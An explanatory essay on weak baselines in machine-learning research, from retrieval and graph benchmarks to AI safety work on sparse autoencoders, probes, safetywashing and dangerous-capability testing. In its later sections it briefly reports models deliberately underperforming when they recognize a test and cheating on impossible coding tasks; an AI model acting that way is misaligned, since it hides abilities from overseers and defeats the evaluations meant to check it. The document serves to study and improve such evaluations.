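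Even when critics are usually right, many of their refutations can be wrong. Suppose critics re-test 100 claims, of which 30 are false. They correctly refute 90% of the false claims (27) but mistakenly refute 20% of the sound ones (14). About a third of their 41 refutations are then wrong (14 ÷ 41 = 34%). If the original authors catch half of the mistaken refutations before publication, the share falls to 21% (7 ÷ 34).

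Authors need to see a critique, with its code and data, before it is published, because they know their own method best and can often spot a wrong setting quickly. They should not be able to block the critique or delay it indefinitely, so they need a deadline for responding, and independent reviewers should decide whether to publish it. The authors' reply should appear alongside the critique, and if the critique turns out to be wrong, its correction should be as easy to find as the critique itself.

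Authors have none of this protection on social media. Schaeffer and colleagues call what happens there "digital frontier justice", in which the size of someone's audience can matter more than the evidence. It can harm authors whose work was sound, but it can also help authors defend flawed work by pointing out that their paper passed peer review and the criticism did not.

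## Whether corrections change later research

The min-p critique won a prize, but that doesn't show that anyone now tunes rival samplers more carefully. To find out whether a correction changes later work, researchers have to repeat the same check years later, as they have in document retrieval, the study of how search systems rank documents.

### The same survey, ten years apart

Retrieval researchers test their methods on shared collections of documents and queries, with human judgments of which documents are relevant. Many collections come from TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations. The usual score is average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list. If two documents are relevant and a system ranks them first and fourth, its precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so its average precision is the mean of the two, 0.75.

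Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues warned in *Improvements that don't add up* (2009) that researchers mostly reported only their own results, so nobody noticed the lack of overall improvement. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, they tabulated results from 108 papers published between 1998 and 2008. Many papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard TREC collections showed no upward trend. On one collection, Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published after its release.

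Gains over a weak baseline may not add up because different techniques can fix the same problem. For example, one technique might add synonyms to a query, while another adds words from the first documents found. Each improves a basic system, but if both find the same documents that system missed, combining them helps little more than using one.

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues tested ten newer techniques on 101 baseline systems. The techniques often improved weak systems significantly, but they almost never improved strong ones and commonly made them worse. By then, 76 papers had cited the 2009 study, and it had inspired workshops on more rigorous evaluation. Strong baselines were still uncommon in the recent papers that Kharazmi and colleagues examined.

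Kharazmi and colleagues also found that readers had overinterpreted the 2009 study. Its graphs compared the scores of systems given only a short query with the best TREC scores, which often came from much longer queries. When they kept only the short queries, some published results beat the best TREC scores, and on two collections most did. The finding about weak baselines held up, but the claim that retrieval had made no progress was too strong.

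In December 2018, Jimmy Lin complained in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that neural retrieval papers had the same fault. His evidence was two recent papers whose neural methods did no better than well-tuned keyword search. Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, then checked this on a larger scale in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They collected every paper they could find with results on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles from 2004, and extracted average precision from 109 of them.

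In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median entry in the original 2004 evaluation. In 65 (60%), even the best result was below that of an untuned keyword system with query expansion. Such a system searches once, adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. The 18 neural papers were no better, since eight of them had a baseline below the 2004 median.

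Some of the 109 papers were about speed or other goals, so a low score did not always mean a failed attempt at a better ranking. The survey also covers only one collection. But it shows that authors could still publish comparisons with very weak baselines ten years after a widely cited warning.

### A skeptic overtaken by BERT

Lin had also doubted that neural networks improved document ranking without the huge logs of searches and clicks that only search companies have. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding five neural models to a well-tuned keyword system. Only one brought a significant gain, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. They had used the same software package for all five models, which might have put some at a disadvantage, but Yates and colleagues later got similar results with different software and more models, according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*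 (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020).

Meanwhile, Google had released BERT in October 2018. In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho used it on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries from Microsoft. For each query, a system earns 1 point if the first relevant passage is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. The best score was 0.281 on January 2, and BERT scored 0.359 five days later. Within weeks, at least two other teams confirmed that BERT worked well.

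BERT soon worked on Robust04 too. Lin's own group reported significant gains over its strong keyword baseline in March 2019, in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, four months before Yang and colleagues presented their critique at a conference. Dai and Callan, who worked independently of Lin, also found that BERT beat earlier methods, in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019). Later that year, Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, narrowly passed the 2009 record:

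| Result on Robust04 | Year | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Median entry in the original evaluation (short queries) | 2004 | 0.258 |
| Untuned keyword search with query expansion | 2019 | 0.290 |
| Best of five older neural models, added to tuned keyword search | 2019 | 0.315 |
| Best entry in the original evaluation | 2004 | 0.333 |
| Record before BERT, from a combination of systems | 2009 | 0.3686 |
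| BERT, added to untuned keyword search | 2019 | 0.3697 |

A lead of 0.001 over the old record could easily be chance with about 250 queries. The gain of 0.08 from adding BERT to the keyword system is far more convincing.

In December 2019, a year after the first article, Lin wrote *The neural hype, justified!* to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". 欅 (2022) notes in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク*, a Japanese account of the episode, that Lin has since become a leading researcher in neural retrieval.

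Lin withdrew the doubts about neural ranking, but the baselines in older papers were still weak. The 2019 survey was right about those papers, but it was a poor predictor of how later neural networks would perform. The older models had to learn what makes a document relevant from a few hundred judged queries. BERT had already learned a great deal about language from ordinary text, and it could also learn relevance from other collections. The record on Robust04 came from a BERT model trained on web passages and tweets, but not on any of Robust04's news articles.

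A lack of training data was a real obstacle. In experiments that Lin, Nogueira and Yates describe, BERT barely beat keyword search on MS MARCO after training on 20,000 examples, and did worse with fewer. Researchers overcame this because they suddenly had a pretrained model and a large public dataset. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) add in *MS MARCO* that before BERT, some neural methods had already shown gains over traditional search on that dataset's public leaderboard.

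### What citations can show

Researchers have also used citations to look for the effect of corrections. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) reported that studies in psychology, economics and social science that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and that later papers seldom mentioned the failure. In biomedicine, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) found that authors kept citing retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction.

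In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) disputes the first of these findings. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. In their data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, so chance differences can easily look real under this model. Raff repeated the analysis in six ways, and the failed studies did not have more citations in any of them. The six results differed on whether successful studies had more.

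Raff then modeled how citations accumulate each year, separately for each field. Papers that replicated successfully had more citations in medicine, but there was no clear difference in psychology, economics or social science. In a separate analysis of machine learning papers, reproducible papers and papers with shared code had more citations.

The results may differ partly because a "successful replication" means something different in each field. In psychology, it usually means that an effect appears again in new participants, and a later author can cite the effect without repeating the experiment. Machine learning researchers often build on a method by running it, so a method that others can get to work may collect more citations. The samples also differ, since the psychology and economics papers came mostly from prominent journals, while many of the machine learning papers were ones that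 Raff had been interested in reproducing. The results are also only correlations, which could arise because careful, well-funded teams write papers that are both more reproducible and more widely read.

None of this shows whether machine learning researchers respond to corrections. Raff compared reproducible papers with irreproducible ones, rather than the same papers before and after a critique. Reproducible papers can also have weak baselines. Citation counts don't distinguish between authors who rely on a result, copy it into a table or criticize it. The 2009 retrieval study was cited often but seems to have had little effect on which baselines researchers chose.

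### Flawed graph datasets that stay in use

Graph learning provides a more recent check on whether corrections change later research. Several of its popular datasets, including Texas, Cornell, Wisconsin, Actor and Squirrel, are meant to test whether a neural network can use the links between items, such as web pages, when linked items often belong to different classes. In 2023, Platonov and colleagues documented flaws in these datasets and published replacements.

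Ritzert lists three problems with the old datasets: they are small, some have test data leakage, and a plain network that ignores the links does very well on them. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, the best known score for a plain network beats every graph method in the paper. Such a dataset is therefore a poor test of a new graph method.

Yet 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers in Ritzert's analysis used the old datasets, and their use was rising. The percentage is of papers that used at least one of five groups of benchmarks, not of all graph-learning papers. Some papers may also have used both old and new datasets and relied mainly on the new ones. Still, two years should have been enough for most authors to hear of the problems. Use of the TU datasets, another old group, has declined, so researchers do sometimes abandon a benchmark.

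Better datasets don't prevent weak baselines, either. On Amazon-ratings, one of the 2023 replacements, 45% of the results tables had at least one baseline below an already published score.

### Copied tables and lost records

A wrong number can outlast its correction because authors copy it. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens with BEIR, a retrieval benchmark of 18 datasets. Researchers mostly learned of each other's scores from tables in papers and copied them into their own. Correcting the first paper doesn't correct the copies, and an author who finds the same score in five papers may mistake them for five independent confirmations. The low metric-learning scores from 2016 spread this way.

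Raff found that machine learning papers with more tables had more citations, and suggested that researchers may cite these papers because their results are easy to reuse. If so, a paper with a large table of badly tuned baselines could be especially influential.

Copying published scores also keeps old datasets in use. An author who switches to a new dataset has no scores to copy and must run every baseline again. Reviewers who know the old datasets may also ask for results on them. An author therefore gains little from switching before everyone else does.

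Sometimes scores can't be compared because papers use different test data. The 108 papers in the 2009 retrieval survey used 83 different test collections, made by splitting or combining 11 original ones. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues found researchers averaging scores over different subsets of BEIR's 18 datasets.

A central record would let authors and reviewers look up the best known score for a baseline, but such records often disappear. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues launched EvaluatIR, a central record for retrieval. They recognized that using it would be awkward, because few new methods could compete with established systems and reviewers might reject them. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, by Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, quotes Lin as saying that EvaluatIR "never gained traction". BEIR's creators shared a spreadsheet of results, but researchers had to contact them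 to add a score, and the spreadsheet soon fell out of use.

The largest loss came in July 2025, when Meta shut down Papers with Code, a website that collected leaderboards for thousands of benchmarks. Hugging Face introduced a page of trending papers as a successor, but that doesn't help researchers find out how well a baseline should score. In 2026, Ritzert still named a site called Papers with Code, at a different address, as the best-known leaderboard in machine learning.

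### Checklists, shared code and leaderboards

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy on sharing code in 2019. Pineau and colleagues later reported that more of the accepted papers came with code. Both measures started together, so it is hard to tell how much the checklist contributed. More shared code doesn't mean better baselines, because the code may omit the baselines, as it did in the 2022 recommender papers. Nobody seems to have measured whether checklists lead authors to tune their baselines more.

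The evidence that leaderboards help is slightly better. Papers understated baselines less often on the graph datasets with a maintained leaderboard, but also on another group of datasets, which Ritzert describes as relatively recent. Newer datasets may have low rates only because they have fewer earlier results that could expose a weak baseline.

A leaderboard can also make a real advance easier to recognize, as MS MARCO's did for BERT. MS MARCO's organizers limit how often each team can submit, publish every submission and keep some queries out of the public score to detect overfitting. Craswell and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of queries by drawing 1,000 random samples of them. The top system for ranking documents stayed first in 91% of the samples and the top system for ranking passages in 73%, and neither fell below third place. Their leads were therefore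 unlikely to be luck, although the test didn't measure whether the baselines were well tuned.

Rerunning old methods now often takes so little computing that researchers don't need to copy scores from earlier papers. Fröbe and colleagues ran 50 standard retrieval methods on 32 tasks in less than a week on a medium-sized computer cluster. BEIR has included a standard keyword baseline from the start, and the first neural models of one popular type scored below that baseline overall. In the 2023 comparison by Kamalloo and colleagues, the keyword baseline averaged 0.429 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the four neural models scored slightly lower, and the best scored 0.474.

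## AI safety methods re-tested against simple alternatives

Weak baselines also affect AI safety research. The clearest examples come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A developer who could read a model's internal state might notice that it was deceiving a user even when its answers looked fine. From 2023, many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading that internal state. In early 2025, three groups compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods.

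### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so the activations shift one way when a text is about baseball and another way when it is about cooking.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier based on one such direction. To detect harmful requests, a researcher records the model's activations on labeled examples and fits a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high. It can only detect concepts that someone has labeled examples of.

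A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. This small network converts the activations x into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from those features. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ is the penalty for each feature used. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one understandable concept. Because an SAE can have a million features, they usually have another language model label each one by looking at texts in which it is active.

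*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it writes. Adding a multiple of the baseball direction should make the model write about baseball, and a developer might hope to suppress deception the same way. The direction can come from an SAE or from labeled examples.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE features than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected SAEs to help most where ordinary probes struggle, so they also created four difficult conditions: very little training data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

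With so many SAE probes to choose from, the best test score could be due to luck. So on each dataset the researchers picked the method with the best validation score, as a practitioner would, and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes did not improve test scores on average, even with little data or imbalanced classes. In the other two conditions, validation scores would be misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

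For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature had responded to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a suitable way to use the whole text. Anthropic had used the same method for its baseline as for its SAE probes, but taking the highest value works poorly for raw activations.

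In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their study doesn't rule out that better-tuned SAE probes could outperform the baselines. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a probe only slightly.

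### AxBench: prompting beats steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on two of Google's Gemma models. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. They trained the methods that needed training on 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

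For steering, the model responded to ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a response that includes the concept still scores zero if it gets no points for fluency or for following the instruction.

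| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This baseline beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at both tasks.

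Bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection score, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Using the example texts to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so the concepts were easy to recognize from vocabulary alone. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal. It matched SAE features to the topic tags people gave posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

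This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench results suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is weak. Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was measured on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler topics than it had in AxBench, and LoRA might have too. They also chose topics for which the SAE had a good feature, while the concepts in AxBench were sampled from the published list.

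AxBench calls its prompting baseline somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts. This matters more for safety than for generating a text about baseball, because steering would be most useful for safety when instructions fail. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behavior by only 5% to 10% in several benchmarks. Prompting's success in AxBench is therefore not a reason to rely on it for safety.

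### Google DeepMind's negative result

In the third comparison, published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions. Their Google DeepMind team had built Gemma Scope, so it had good reason to hope that SAEs would perform better. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. They expected a probe using only a few SAE features to be less affected by accidental patterns in the training data, and so to generalize better to unfamiliar requests.

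An ordinary linear probe generalized better than probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new requests. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

To test whether the SAEs were losing information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the originals. Its AUC on the new requests was 0.048 lower than that of the probe trained on the originals, so the SAEs had discarded relevant information. The team is unsure why the features did so badly, since "harmful intent" may not be a single concept inside the model.

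The team made SAE research a lower priority, citing its own study and the other two. The three studies aren't fully independent, since all used Gemma Scope and two share authors. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with different SAEs on a Llama model. The result was also good news for safety, because a linear probe takes very little compute to run and could help companies monitor their models for misuse.

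### Looking for unknown concepts

All three studies tested whether a method could detect or produce a concept chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the wrong use for an SAE. A probe requires a concept to be specified first, while an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought of, such as an unexpected cause of bias in a model's decisions. They say the negative results come from tasks with known concepts, and the recent positive results come from tasks that involve discovering unknown ones.

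Smith and colleagues, who criticized SAEs, also found some evidence that they are useful. While preparing their data, they noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar differences before training the final probes, so SAEs helped clean the data on which the linear probe then outperformed them.

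Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written texts. An SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a period. They later found the same flaw without SAEs, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. But by then they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have found the flaw with the probe alone.

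In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, a single SAE feature often disagreed with the labels. For 1,000 of the sentences, the majority label from three language models differed from the dataset's label 25% of the time. Logistic regression also flagged mislabeled sentences, but the SAE feature classified those sentences considerably more accurately.

These examples make it plausible that SAEs are useful for discovery, but they are individual finds with no fair comparison. A better test would give the same flawed datasets or models to researchers with and without SAEs and count how many faults each group found in the same time.

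### An untrained network as a control

A tool for discovering what a network has learned must not find things that aren't there. One check is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If its explanations are just as convincing for that network, they are not evidence of what a trained network has learned.

In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, popularized a control for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same picture, much like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in any image. Others, such as Grad-CAM, produced different maps, as they should.

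In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. To score each SAE feature, they prompted a language model to describe what activates the feature, then prompted it separately to recognize further examples using that description. Features whose descriptions worked better scored higher.

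For the larger models, the scores were similar with trained and random weights. In a further control, the researchers gave each token new random activations every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the scores were similar because even a random network usually treats the same word similarly. An SAE can then find a feature for that word, and a description such as "active on the word *river*" is easy to confirm.

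The features did differ in other ways. In random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in the later layers of trained networks they responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't prove that SAEs capture what a network learned in training, not that SAEs capture none of it.

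In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Recovering features from real activations may be easier or harder, but nobody can measure this directly because the true features are unknown.

### Safetywashing

So far the question has been whether a method beats a simple alternative. For safety benchmarks, the simple alternative is a more capable model. If such a model scores higher without any extra safety work, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this *safetywashing* in their paper of that name, and they measured how easily it could happen:

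1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine.
2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component). This single number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.
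4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) if there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

If two lists rank five models in the same order except that the last two are swapped, the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

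| Benchmark | What a higher score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without discrimination | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
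| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the topic. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. If one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. In the study, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy across language models was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

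If a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence of work on safety in particular. The benchmark can still be useful, since avoiding misconceptions is good whatever the cause. Some of the correlation could arise because newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 among base models, which developers have not yet trained as chat assistants.

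A more capable model can also be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design weapons.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, which is true of 52.7%. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

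2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

which is more than five of the 21 models with valid results. F1 also had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test. For the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognized, the correlation was only 0.16. Whether R-Judge "tracks capability" therefore depends on which of its numbers one reports.

Wang and colleagues also found that such correlations are unreliable with few models. Among their first seven models, those that carried out less of the harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognizing harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, which is better, but any single correlation could still be inaccurate.

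### Safety training with an equal-compute baseline

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids much of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested a new training method this way. The method replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but was trained only on the usual data.

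The new version did better on 44 of 53 safety and health evaluations that the researchers had not trained on, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, where the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

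A bigger model or a longer training run can't explain these gains. But the error bars cover only variation between test samples, not chance differences between training runs. The baseline also had no alternative safety data in place of the new conversations, so the comparison shows that the conversations helped, but not that they are the best way to teach these traits. OpenAI both developed the method and ran the tests, and some of the evaluations are internal. Outside re-tests would be especially useful because many claimed defenses against the misuse of AI models have proved weaker under stronger testing.

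## Capability tests that read too high or too low

AI companies also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and use the scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. The decision usually depends on whether the model's score passes a fixed threshold, so an error in the score can lead to the wrong choice even if it doesn't change how the models rank.

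### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a company has 100 test tasks and adds strict safeguards to any model that can solve at least half of them.

Model A can solve 60 tasks, but on 15 of them it lacks a tool it needs or the testers' software cuts it off before it finishes. This is weak *elicitation*, meaning that the testers put too little effort into the prompts, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. Model B can solve only 45 tasks, but its training data happened to contain the answers to another 15.

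| Model | True ability | Fault in the test | Measured score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Weak elicitation | 45% | The company misses a danger |
| B | 45% | Contamination | 60% | The company raises a false alarm |

A false alarm costs the company money and may keep a useful product from its customers, but testers can correct it by writing new tasks. A miss may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. If the company thinks weak elicitation could hide up to 15 points, it can lower its threshold to 35%. It will then catch model A, but it will also restrict models whose true ability is from 35% to 49%.

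The two faults can also cancel out. A model that loses 15 points to weak elicitation and gains 15 from contamination gets the right score by accident. If the testers then remove the leaked tasks but don't improve the elicitation, the score will be 15 points too low.

Elicitation resembles tuning, but the incentives can be reversed. Researchers who propose a method have every reason to tune it. A company that wants to release a model has less reason to bring out its most dangerous abilities, although it will try hard to get a high score on a coding benchmark. A failed test can't prove that a model lacks an ability, just as a re-test can't prove that a baseline was tuned enough, because the testers may simply have used the wrong prompt. Solving a genuinely new task does show that the model can do it.

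Better prompts may not help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) treats this possibility separately from elicitation in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Faulty answer keys can also hide ability. Corrections to FrontierMath doubled GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems.

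### People as the baseline

A score of 60% means little unless readers know how well people do on the same tasks, so companies often compare models with human experts. This human baseline can be weak too. Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that human baselines in model evaluations need more rigor and transparency.

A human baseline from only a few people can be too imprecise to support a comparison. Suppose four experts average 50% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 26% to 74%, so a model that scores 62% has not clearly beaten experts in general. With 40 experts and the same spread, the interval would be 45% to 55%. The model's lead over the average expert would then be convincing, though about a fifth of such experts would still score higher than the model.

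Low effort or poor preparation can also lower the human score and make the model look better than it is. An unpaid expert who could score 65% might give up after four-fifths of the questions and get 52%. Someone with the right degree may never have used the test's software, or may know little about the particular subject. Recruiting only leading specialists can have the opposite effect. A model that loses to them might still give a beginner dangerous help. To measure that help, testers would have to compare beginners working with and without the model.

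Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, companies should state how many people took part in any human comparison, what their qualifications were, how the company recruited them and what resources they could use. If there was no human comparison, the company should explain why and give another point of reference. These details let readers recognize a weak comparison.

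### Does AI speed up AI research?

If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Testing whether AI speeds up research this much requires comparing work done with AI to the same work done without it, and such comparisons are rare.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 programmers who had an average of five years' experience on their own projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether the programmer could use AI. Random assignment keeps programmers from choosing AI only for the tasks where it helps most, and it should spread easy and hard tasks fairly evenly between the two conditions.

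The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and to programmers who already knew their code very well. METR (2026) has since collected new data on how AI accelerates software developers, and the 2025 figure is not a reliable description of current tools. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened remains relevant, because companies still rely partly on their employees' impressions. Repeating the trial would be harder now, since programmers who depend on AI may refuse to take part or withhold tasks they don't want to do without it.

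#### OpenAI's completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often agents finish the research tasks that employees give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

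The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, which could account for part of the improvement. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If employees then learn what agents are good at and assign them more easy tasks, so that 72% are easy, the rate rises to 46% even though the agents are no better. The agents probably did improve as well, given how much models improved in 2026, but separating the two effects would require giving the March agents the October tasks.

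Even a correct success rate doesn't show how much time AI saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher does the task alone whenever it fails. If instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of almost a third. If instructing and checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than working without AI. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, which could save more time, but they complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

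#### Google DeepMind's steady index

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computation and organizational investment.

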